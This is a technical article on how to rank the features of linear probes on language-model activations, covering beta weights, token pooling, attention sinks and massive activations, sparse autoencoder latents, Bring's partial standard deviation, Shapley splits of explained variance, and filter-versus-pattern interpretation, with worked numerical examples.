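A researcher also decides which tokens to include, and this can matter far more than the choice of texts. Aparin and Gaintseva computed the coefficient of variation of the vector's length for three sets of tokens, averaging over ten corpora. Four of their seven models show the pattern:

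| Model | Generated tokens | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 7.2% | 478.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 89.6% | 8.8% | 126.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 52.7% | 99.6% |

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the high values in the last column mostly to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of the text, that receive a large share of the model's attention almost regardless of what they are. In the Llama and Qwen models, the vector at the first position can be far longer than the others. Including it in a sample with ordinary tokens inflates the variation, but less so as the number of ordinary tokens grows.

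A single token can cause this much variation. If the first token has a vector of length 100 and the other 99 have vectors of length 1, the coefficient of variation of the lengths is about 495%, close to the figure for Qwen, but it falls to zero when the first token is excluded.

The effect on a probe depends on how the researcher combines the tokens. For example, a residual-stream coordinate might be 1,000 on the first token of every text and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere. If each token is a separate example and texts are 100 tokens long, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 100, compared with 1 without the first tokens. If the researcher averages over tokens, the first token adds 20 to the average of a 50-token text but only 2 to that of a 500-token text, so the coordinate mostly measures text length. If the researcher takes the maximum, the result is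 1,000 for every text, so the standard deviation is zero. This choice alone, which papers don't always report, could put the same coordinate at the top or the bottom of a ranking.

Refitting the probe would also change the raw weight b, which might offset some of the change in the standard deviation s. The worst case is when a researcher fits the probe on the last token but computes s over all tokens. The product b × s then doesn't describe the variation of any term in the probe's score. The standard deviation has to come from the same pooled values that the probe receives.

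The obvious fix is to leave out the first token. Another option for a residual-stream probe is to divide each vector by its length before fitting, which seems to reduce accuracy very little. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva's probes scored 81.6% on a truthfulness dataset with the original vectors and 81.1% with vectors of equal length. On a sentiment dataset, the scores were 92.5% and 92.4%. Probes that received only the length were right about 53 to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. At least for properties like these, differences in length can increase a feature's standard deviation while carrying almost no information about the property.

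### One probe with two rankings

A small change in the sample can reverse the ranking in the French-text probe. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 29 on French legal documents, which make up 14% of the first set of prompts, and 0 on everything else. A's standard deviation is then 29 × √(0.14 × 0.86), or about 10, as before.

The second set is mostly chat messages, and only 1% is French legal documents. Neuron A's standard deviation falls to 29 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.9. Neuron B's standard deviation is the same in both sets.

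| Neuron | Raw weight | s, first set | Beta weight, first set | s, second set | Beta weight, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.87 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neuron A ranks first on the first set and neuron B on the second. The probe is the same for both sets, so it gives any particular text the same score. B overtakes A when French legal documents make up less than about 1.3% of the sample. If the sample had none, A's beta weight would be zero, and a probe trained on that sample could not learn a weight for A.

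### Comparing rankings across datasets

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the same property on two datasets and finds different neurons at the top. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents the property differently in the two settings. Before doing so, the researcher should separate the two parts of the change:

β₂ / β₁ = (b₂ / b₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

In the second simulation by the University of Virginia Library, x has a raw coefficient (b) of 1 and a standard deviation (s) of 9 in one population, and a b of 2 and an s of 4 in the other. The product b × s falls from 9 to 8 because s drops by more than half while b doubles. The relationship therefore appears slightly weaker in the second population, although it is twice as strong.

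A simple check for a whole ranking is to multiply the unstandardized weights from the first dataset by the features' standard deviations in the second. If this reproduces most of the second dataset's ranking, the two rankings differ mainly because the features' spreads differ. The same check works for two checkpoints of one model if each feature's unit has stayed the same.

Grace and Bollen (2005), in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, suggest another option, which is to replace the sample's standard deviation with a "relevant range" that the researcher chooses and states. Their example is a study of how plants recovered at 90 sites in California after wildfires. Plant cover reached 153% in the first year (layers of plants can overlap) and 270% in later years. They use 0 to 270% as the range for cover so that results from different years are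 standardized in the same way. For elevation and fire severity, they use the observed ranges to avoid assuming that the relationships hold beyond them.

For probes, the equivalent is to compute each feature's standard deviation once on a reference corpus, and use it for every dataset:

β_ref = b × s_ref

The description of the reference sample has to specify the texts, the token positions, the pooling method and whether the first token is included. When the standard deviations from that sample (s_ref) are used for both datasets, any difference between their rankings comes from the raw weights (b). The researcher must compute s_ref and b on the same version of the network, because rescaling a neuron changes both.

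Using standard deviations from a fixed reference corpus makes rankings consistent, but the order still depends on which corpus is chosen. For the French probe, A ranks above B in every sample if the first set of prompts is the reference, but B ranks above A if the chat messages are. King would also object that a standard deviation from a reference corpus is no more a common unit than one from the sample.

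A latent that never fires on the reference corpus has s_ref = 0 and drops out of the ranking, however much it matters in the dataset under study. This could easily happen to latents for a specialized property when the reference is a general web corpus. Grace and Bollen also warn that using a wide range assumes the slope is the same across all of it. A weight learned on chat messages may not hold at the much larger activations found in legal documents.

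The best reference is usually the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For a probe that will monitor user conversations, this means a sample of such conversations with their natural balance of classes. If the researcher only wants to explain why scores differ within one benchmark, the benchmark's own standard deviations are the right ones. In either case, Grace and Bollen recommend publishing the raw coefficients along with the quantities used to standardize them. Other researchers can then recompute the ranking for their own population.

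## What one standard deviation means for non-normal activations

Even when two features are standardized on the same reference sample, one standard deviation can mean different things for each if their activations are distributed differently. If a feature is normally distributed, an increase of one standard deviation from the mean moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th, and about two-thirds of examples lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Many features in neural networks are zero most of the time or occasionally take huge values, so neither of these facts necessarily holds for them.

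A ReLU neuron is a mild case. Suppose its input follows a standard normal distribution. The neuron turns the negative half of these inputs into zeros, so its activation has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. One standard deviation above the mean is 0.98, a fairly ordinary activation. One standard deviation below is −0.18, which the neuron cannot produce. The beta weight still measures how much the neuron's term in the probe's score varies, but a change of one standard deviation from the mean is possible only upward.

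The problem is worse for autoencoder latents, such as the earlier pair that fire in half of the texts and in 1% of them. Suppose each latent is either on or off and adds 2 to the score when it is on. If p is the share of texts in which it is on, then

β = 2 × √(p(1 − p))

The common latent has a beta weight of 1.0 and the rare one has a beta weight of 0.20. One standard deviation is half the distance between off and on for the common latent and a tenth of the distance between off and on for the rare one. Whenever the rare latent is on, it is therefore about ten standard deviations above its mean.

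Replacing the common latent's activation with its mean changes the probe's scores by 1.0 (root mean square), while doing the same for the rare latent changes them by 0.20. The common latent is therefore the better one to keep in a smaller probe meant to give similar scores on the same mix of texts.

In the texts where they fire, however, both latents multiply the odds by about 7.4, so the fivefold gap is misleading there. If the rare latent fired in a conversation that a monitoring probe flagged, it matters as much as the common one in explaining why. To reach a beta weight of 1.0, the rare latent would have to add about 10 to the score, which multiplies the odds by more than 20,000.

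### Dividing by two standard deviations

*Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) addresses a related mismatch in ordinary regressions. The coefficient on a yes-or-no variable compares 0 with 1. If the variable is split evenly, its standard deviation is 0.5, so its coefficient covers two standard deviations, whereas the coefficient on a standardized continuous variable covers only one. Gelman therefore proposes dividing continuous inputs by two standard deviations and leaving yes-or-no inputs alone. Each coefficient then describes a move from a low value to a high one.

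In his main example, Gelman predicts Americans' party identification using the 1992 National Election Study. The raw coefficients are −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for each point on a scale of the parents' party. Dividing the parents' score by two standard deviations raises its coefficient to 1.66, well above the race coefficient in magnitude. Dividing by one standard deviation would give about 0.83, which is below it, so the ranking of the two variables depends on the factor of two.

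The choice between dividing by one or two standard deviations matters only when some inputs are rescaled and others are not. If a probe standardizes every feature, dividing by two standard deviations instead of one doubles all the beta weights and leaves their order unchanged.

Gelman's rule also works less well for lopsided variables, as Gelman acknowledges in a footnote. For a binary variable split 90% to 10%, two standard deviations equal only 0.6, so the coefficient reflects 60% of the change from 0 to 1. Gelman suggests this may be reasonable because a full comparison could overstate the importance of a rare subset. But the shortfall is much larger for the rare latent in the example. Scaling by two standard deviations gives 2.0 for the common latent, its full effect, and 0.40 for the rare one, a fifth of its full effect.

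### What activation distributions look like

Some activations are close enough to normal that the difference doesn't matter much. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports almost no skew in GPT-2's activations and a kurtosis of 3.66 on film reviews and 3.94 on encyclopedia entries, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found more mixed results over 100 million tokens. It focuses on universal neurons, which recur in models trained from different random starting points. The other neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as in a normal distribution. Universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, with values that were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. A standard deviation is therefore often hardest to interpret for the neurons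 that researchers would most like to find.

These figures are for the values before the nonlinearity, which can make the tails heavier. In the ReLU example, the nonlinearity raises the kurtosis from 3 to 5.4.

Autoencoder latents range from common to very rare. In the Gemma-2-9b autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim use, about 2.5% of latents are active at a time on average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of latents in such autoencoders are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It also presents evidence that these dense latents reflect something real in the residual stream. When the subspace they occupy was removed, a retrained autoencoder learned almost no new ones. A probe on latents can therefore easily include both common and rare ones, like those in the on/off example.

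Pooling over tokens changes the shape of these distributions. If a latent fires independently on 1% of tokens, it fires at least once in about 87% of 200-token texts, so a probe trained on the maximum over tokens would get a nonzero value for it in most texts. Real latents tend to fire in clusters, which would lower that share, but a latent's per-token firing rate can still be a poor guide to the shape of the probe's input.

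Residual-stream coordinates can be the most extreme. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence of this in BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 768 coordinates. It identified two coordinates, 308 and 381, whose learned scales and offsets were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at such outlier coordinates.

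*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports a coordinate with a mean of 180 in the last layer of XLNet, an early language model. The remaining coordinates averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The probe's constant can offset a large mean. A bigger problem is that the coordinates with the highest variance often had different distributions for the first token, full stops and all other tokens. The standard deviation of such a coordinate mostly measures the distance between these groups.

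Massive activations are huge values that occur on very few tokens, unlike outlier coordinates, which are large on many. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. Such values appeared in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues also found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, but none of these contained the massive activations.

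Sun and colleagues then measured how much the massive activations vary over 100 texts. The largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which is only about 6% of the mean but hundreds of times the standard deviation of a typical activation. When they removed this variation by setting the massive activations to their means, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero instead raised perplexity to infinity. The model therefore depends heavily on the level of these activations and hardly at all on their variation, but a beta weight uses their standard deviation and ignores their mean.

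Newer models have similar extremes. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that all of them had outlier coordinates averaging at least eight standard deviations above the mean. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has no massive activations, but *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that some of the model's coordinates are still consistently large across tokens.

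Extreme values fall on single coordinates of the residual stream, even though one can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at some point in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. They also computed the kurtosis across all the coordinates of each token's vector, which would be about 3 if the model's concepts pointed in random directions. It was far higher, and a random rotation of the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

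Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalization as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They mainly suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, shows this kurtosis rising during training and concludes that Adam is responsible. A coordinate's large spread may therefore be partly a by-product of training rather than a sign that it carries more information.

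Kurtosis also depends on the architecture. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a modified design that reached the same loss with up to orders of magnitude lower kurtosis in some activations. However, extreme activations are not always easy to remove. Vemula gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output, and the massive activations reappeared in that channel.

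### Sampling error in the standard deviation

A standard deviation computed from a sample is only an estimate, and heavy tails make it less precise because it then depends on a few extreme examples. With n independent examples, its relative error is roughly

√((kurtosis − 1) / (4n))

For a feature that is either on or off, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This gives the following errors for a sample of 1,000 texts:

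| Feature | Kurtosis | Relative error of s |
|---|---|---|
| Latent on in 50% of texts | 1 | about 0% |
| Normal neuron | 3 | 2% |
| ReLU of a standard normal | 5.4 | 3% |
| Latent on in 1% of texts | 98 | 16% |
| Latent on in 0.1% of texts | 998 | 50% |

In a sample of 1,000 texts, the 1% latent is on in about 10, give or take 3, and the estimate of its standard deviation depends on those few texts. Measuring it as precisely as a normal neuron's would take about 50,000 texts instead of 1,000. With 1,000 texts, beta weights of 0.20 and 0.23 for two such latents are practically indistinguishable, even before counting the error in the raw weights. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a sample of 1,000 tokens from a few texts provides even less precision than the formula gives.

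Massive activations can make a sample estimate of the standard deviation almost meaningless. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest one has a mean of about −1,278 and occurs only at the first token. If texts are 4,096 tokens long and the coordinate is close to zero elsewhere, its standard deviation across all tokens is about 20. But no random sample of 1,000 tokens gives an estimate close to 20. The sample has a 78% chance of including no first token, and the estimate would then probably be below 1. If it includes exactly one, the estimate is about 40.

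This formula uses the kurtosis of one coordinate across examples. Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token, so their values should not be used here. A coordinate that was always 20 would raise the kurtosis they measured, but its own standard deviation would be zero and easy to estimate.

### Positive and negative activations

A neuron in a gated layer can have large activations of either sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A negative activation adds the reverse of that vector, which can affect the output quite differently.

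Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), has an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. It does so through its negative activations, the only ones that occur while its gate is open. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

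Some researchers therefore treat the two signs as separate units. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, called them the neuron's two poles in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related ones. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one counts.

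Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellows program, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs.

If the two signs do have different jobs, a single standard deviation combines them, and a linear probe has to use the same weight for both. Suppose a neuron is at −4 in 2% of texts, all of them about religion, and at +1 in another 30% that have nothing to do with religion. A probe for religion that gives this neuron a negative weight also lowers the score of the 30% for no good reason. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the neuron into two features before fitting:

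x⁺ = max(x, 0), x⁻ = max(−x, 0)

The probe can then put all its weight on x⁻, which has a standard deviation of 0.56, compared with 0.76 for the unsplit neuron. Flipping the neuron's sign, which a gated layer allows, would only swap the names of the two features.

Splitting doubles the number of features, and comparisons between neurons are fair only if the researcher splits every neuron. A normal neuron with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 becomes two copies of the ReLU example, each with a standard deviation of 0.58. Even if the probe gives each half a weight of the original size, each half has a lower beta weight than an identical neuron that was not split.

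### Alternatives to the standard deviation

Researchers can also replace the standard deviation with another measure of spread, or change the activations before computing the standard deviation. The table shows several of these options for the ReLU neuron, the two latents, and a neuron whose activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both neurons have a raw weight of 1, and each latent adds 2 to the score when it is on.

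| Measure | Normal neuron | ReLU neuron | Latent on in 50% | Latent on in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta weight (b × s) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| b × interquartile range | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0 |
| b × s after clipping at 3 s from the mean | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Beta weight after a rank transform and refit | depends on the new fit | depends on the new fit | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Beta weights after splitting by sign, same weight size | 0.58 and 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
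| Average effect when active | not defined | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Gelman lists comparing these percentiles as an existing option, and *Chapter 44 Standardizing/Rescaling in Regression Models*, a set of course notes, divides a regression's inputs by this range. The range works well when extreme values are errors, because it ignores the top and bottom quarters of the data. But it is zero for any latent that is on in less than a quarter of the texts, so a latent's score could drop from 2 to 0 because it fired in 24% of the texts instead of 26%. In the French-text probe, neuron A would drop from first place to last, because the French legal documents that activate it make up only 14% of the first set of prompts.

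If recent work on neurons is right, the interquartile range also measures the wrong part of a neuron's distribution, because it measures variation where the neuron has the least influence on later computation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. It found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

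Other models depend on more of their neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. Even the model that Tigges and colleagues tested needed 12% once inneratom-ai included the neurons that are always on and ranked all the neurons together. Moderate activations therefore matter more in some models than the first result suggests, but this doesn't justify a measure that gives most latents a score of zero.

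Clipping replaces values beyond some limit with the limit itself. It hardly affects the normal neuron but cuts the rare latent's score from 0.20 to 0.06, because the limit is only 31% of the latent's active value. If the researcher clips first and then refits the probe, the weight can grow to compensate and the beta weight returns to 0.20. Clipping works much better for the massive activation in LLaMA2-13B, where limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles remove the effect of the first token and leave a standard deviation that describes ordinary tokens. The same limits would erase a latent that fires in 0.5% of texts. A quirk of the first token and a rare concept both appear as a few extreme values, so a researcher has to check which tokens produce them to distinguish the two.

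A rank transform replaces each activation with its position among that feature's activations in the sample. This prevents a massive activation from dominating, because −1,278 becomes the lowest rank. But it has no effect on the beta weight of an on/off latent. Such a latent still has only two values after the transform, so a different raw weight produces the same scores. For other features, the transform discards the difference between a strong activation and an extremely strong one. Logarithms would preserve some of this difference, but they don't work for zeros, which make up most of a latent's values.

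Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardizing or ranking activations made the similarity between two words' vectors better match human judgments. Both methods helped, but standardizing was the most successful overall. They ranked the coordinates within each word's vector rather than the values of one coordinate across many words, so the result is only indirect evidence about probes.

Cammarata is "somewhat against trying to standardize things across all neurons" and would rather trust each neuron's natural sparsity and range. This makes sense for sparsity, because how often a neuron is active does not depend on its units. But its range does depend on them, and in a gated layer the units are arbitrary.

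The average effect when active is the raw weight times the feature's mean activation over the texts in which it is active. It is the only measure in the table that gives the two latents equal importance, so it is the right one for explaining the score of a particular text. It has no clear meaning for a neuron that is always active. It can also rank a latent that fired once in 1,000 texts at the top, based on a single activation and a poorly estimated weight. Requiring a minimum number of active texts, such as 20 or 50, prevents this.

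For latents, publishing how often each one is on as well as its average effect when active (d) avoids having to choose. If the activation is always the same when the latent is on, the beta weight follows directly:

β = d × √(p(1 − p))

If the activation varies, the researcher also needs its variance among the active texts (v), and the size of the beta weight is given by β² = p(1 − p)d² + p·b²·v. A reader can then recalculate the ranking for a population in which the latent is more or less common, as long as its activations stay the same when it is on.

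## Beta weights when activations are correlated

A standard deviation, like every replacement for it, describes one feature at a time. But a probe's weight measures how the probe's output changes with one feature when all the others stay the same, so it depends on which other features are in the probe. When activations are correlated, a feature that carries no information about the property can get a large beta weight.

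Suppose a linear regression probe predicts how formal a text is. Formality, z, has a variance of 1. The length of the text, n, has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to formality. One neuron responds to both, and another responds only to length:

x₁ = z + n

x₂ = n

The probe can recover formality exactly by subtracting x₂ from x₁, so the raw weights are 1 and −1. The standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ are √5 (about 2.24) and 2, which makes the beta weights about 2.24 and −2. By this measure, the two neurons are almost equally important, even though x₂ has no correlation with formality and a probe trained on x₂ alone could do no better than predict the average for every text.

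The second neuron is still useful to the probe. Four-fifths of the variance in x₁ comes from length, and x₂ lets the probe subtract that part. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, warn that a suppressor's beta weight can mislead researchers into thinking that the variable predicts the outcome directly. The usual sign of a suppressor is a large beta weight but a near-zero correlation with the outcome.

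When activations are correlated, the squared beta weights also no longer add up to the variance of the probe's score. In this example, they are 5 and 4, but the score has a variance of only 1 because most of the variation in the two terms cancels.

### Bring's partial standard deviation

Bring (1994) argued in *How to Standardize Regression Coefficients* that the usual definition of a standardized coefficient is inconsistent. Hess gives a short derivation of Bring's result in *Which variables have the biggest effect?* and explains that the inconsistency arises because the coefficient b is adjusted for the other predictors, but the standard deviation s is not.

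In the example, the beta weight of x₁ describes a rise of 2.24 in x₁ while x₂, the length, stays the same. Only a rise of 2.24 standard deviations in formality could produce this. If formality is normally distributed, only about 2.5% of texts are at least that far from the average in either direction. An ordinary change in x₁ is mostly a change in length, so x₂ changes too.

Bring's solution is to measure how much a feature varies when the other features are fixed. The researcher predicts feature j from all the others with a second regression and notes the share of its variance that they explain, R_j². The partial standard deviation is then

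s*_j = s_j × √(1 − R_j²)

and the corrected weight is b_j × s*_j. (The full formula also includes a sample-size correction, which is the same for every feature.) Statistical software often starts from the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R_j²), as Bartoń does in *StdCoef*, a function for the programming language R.

Each neuron in the example explains 80% of the other's variance, so each partial standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, times the ordinary one. Once length is fixed, only formality varies in x₁, so the partial standard deviation of x₁ is 1, the same as the standard deviation of formality. For x₂ it is 0.89. The corrected weights are 1 and −0.89.

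These corrected weights rank features in the same order as their t-values. A t-value is a weight divided by its standard error, which in ordinary least squares is

SE(b_j) = σ / (s_j × √((N − 1)(1 − R_j²)))

Here N is the number of examples and σ is the typical size of the probe's errors. Dividing b_j by this gives

t_j = (b_j × s*_j) × √(N − 1) / σ

The last two quantities are the same for every feature, so they can't affect the order. The formality labels in the example have no errors, so the t-values are infinite. If the labels had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 100 texts would give t-values of about 10 and −8.9. The proof applies to least squares without a penalty. A logistic probe's standard errors also depend on its predicted probabilities, so the match is only approximate for logistic probes.

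For a least-squares probe, the square of the corrected weight is the extra squared error that results from removing the feature and refitting the probe. Ranking by t-value therefore orders features by this increase in error, even though a t-value usually indicates how sure we can be that a weight isn't zero. The square of the beta weight is the extra squared error from replacing the feature with its mean and leaving the other weights unchanged.

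These numbers are quite different for x₂. If a researcher replaces x₂ with its mean, the probe's score becomes z + n, and the squared error is 4 on average. If the researcher then refits the probe without x₂, the weight on x₁ becomes 0.2 and the error falls to 0.8. Beta weights therefore measure how much the current probe relies on a feature, while Bring's version measures how hard the feature is to replace.

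Replaceability can also be a poor guide to importance. If two neurons carry almost the same information about formality, each can replace the other, so both get a corrected weight near zero, even if removing both would ruin the probe. This could easily happen in a language model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found an effective dimensionality of fewer than 100 in activations with 8,192 coordinates, so most of the variation lay along a small number of directions.

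When a probe has more features than examples, the other features can usually predict any given feature perfectly in the sample, so every partial standard deviation is zero. A regularization penalty still makes it possible to fit the probe, but Bring's correction can no longer rank its features.

### Shapley splits of explained variance

Researchers can also divide R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among the probe's features. They add the features one at a time and record how much each one increases R². The increase depends on the order, so they average it over all possible orders.

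With two neurons there are only two orders:

| Order | Increase from x₁ | Increase from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| x₂ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The averages always add up to the R² of the full probe, which is 1 here. Statisticians call this measure LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. Researchers in several fields later rediscovered it under other names, according to Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*. It is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. (Many tools in machine learning use Shapley values to explain single predictions instead, which is a different calculation.)

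The Shapley split handles duplicated features much better than the other measures. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, consider the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 10⁶x₂. Measured by beta weight, x₁ is a trillion times as important as x₂, while Bring's measure gives both features zero importance. The Shapley split gives them equal credit, which seems right, since either feature alone determines the output.

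This also means that a feature with a weight of zero can get credit. If the output depends only on x₁, and x₂ has the same variance and a correlation of ρ with x₁, Owen and Prieur show that x₂ receives a share of ρ²/2. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 40%. This share makes sense as a measure of which neurons carry information about the property, but it is a strange measure of what this probe does, because the probe would give the same scores without x₂.

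For most probes, the exact split is impossible to compute because it requires a regression for every non-empty subset of the features, or 2^d − 1 regressions for d features. With 10 features, there are about a thousand. With 50, a computer fitting a million regressions per second would need about 36 years. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the number of regressions has 1,234 digits.

Researchers can estimate the split from a random sample of orders, but this doesn't help much when there are more neurons than examples. An unpenalized regression fits its training data perfectly once it has as many neurons as examples, so the neurons that come early in an order account for all of the explained variance. It is more practical to group correlated neurons and split the explained variance among the groups. A dozen groups need only 4,095 regressions, though the result doesn't rank the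 neurons within a group.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the method to logistic regression, where the ordinary R² doesn't apply. They replace it with a measure based on the probability the model assigns to the observed labels, and the shares still add up to the total.

### Weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they began using classifiers to interpret brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels, one that picks up both a brain signal and the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, so the second channel gets an equally large weight even though it contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where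 to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the two-neuron example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because formality raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The filter has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, so one can't tell from a single weight which of the two it is for.

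They also give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. For a probe with one output, it is

a = Σw / var(score)

Here w is the list of raw weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. In the example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4. The first entry of the pattern is (5 × 1 − 4 × 1)/1 = 1, and the second is (4 × 1 − 4 × 1)/1 = 0.

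The pattern is the covariance of each feature with the probe's score, divided by the variance of that score. For a least-squares probe, it is also proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, so a researcher can compute the pattern up to a scale factor without fitting a probe. With a yes-or-no label, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the feature's means in the two classes. Ranking features by their difference in means, a popular shortcut, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the pattern.

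Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The data contained a weak signal, a much stronger distractor and random noise. The table shows each estimate's correlation with the true pattern, averaged over 100 datasets.

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Logistic weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
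| Logistic weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Any of these, converted to a pattern | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |

Penalties improved the weights but didn't make them reliable. An L1 penalty makes the filter sparse, but the signal may still appear in many channels. All the filters gave large weights to a corner of the channel grid where the distractor was present but the signal was not, and these weights were stable enough to pass a significance test.

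Standardizing reduces the problem in some cases without removing it. In another of their examples, an uninformative channel gets twice the raw weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel has a much smaller standard deviation, so multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation reverses the order. The uninformative channel's beta weight is then about 0.4 times the size of the informative one's, which is still far from zero.

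A pattern, like raw weights, depends on the units of the activations. Rescaling a neuron's activations multiplies its pattern entry by the same factor, but divides its raw weight by that factor. Neurons with arbitrary units can be compared only after dividing each pattern entry by the neuron's standard deviation, which ranks them by their correlation with the score. In the two-neuron example, the correlations are 0.45 and 0. In the simulation, correlations did worse than patterns because the channels already shared a unit, and dividing by the standard deviation shrank the values where the distractor was strong. By the same argument, covariance is the better measure for residual-stream coordinates, which share a unit, and correlation is better for MLP neurons, whose units are arbitrary.

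A pattern shows where information about the property can be found in this sample, even when that information is there only because the property is correlated with something else. If formal texts in the sample also happened to be longer, x₂ would be correlated with formality and would appear in the pattern, although it responds only to length. Haufe and colleagues also advise checking that the classifier is accurate before interpreting its pattern, since a poor classifier's score contains noise that then shows up in the pattern.

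The measures answer different questions about the same probe:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 1 | −1 | How much does the score change per unit if the other features stay fixed? |
| Beta weight | 2.24 | −2 | How much does this feature's term vary in the current probe? |
| Bring's corrected weight | 1 | −0.89 | How much worse would a refitted probe be without the feature? |
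| Shapley (LMG) split | 0.6 | 0.4 | How much does the feature add to R², averaged over all orders? |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0 | Does the feature carry information about the property by itself? |

The measures disagree more when there is more noise. If the variance of length were 100 instead of 4, the beta weights would be 10.05 and −10, Bring's weights would be 1 and −0.995, and the Shapley split would be 0.505 and 0.495. The covariances would still be 1 and 0. Covariances or correlations are the better measures for finding neurons that represent formality, but removing x₂ to shrink the probe would reduce its accuracy.

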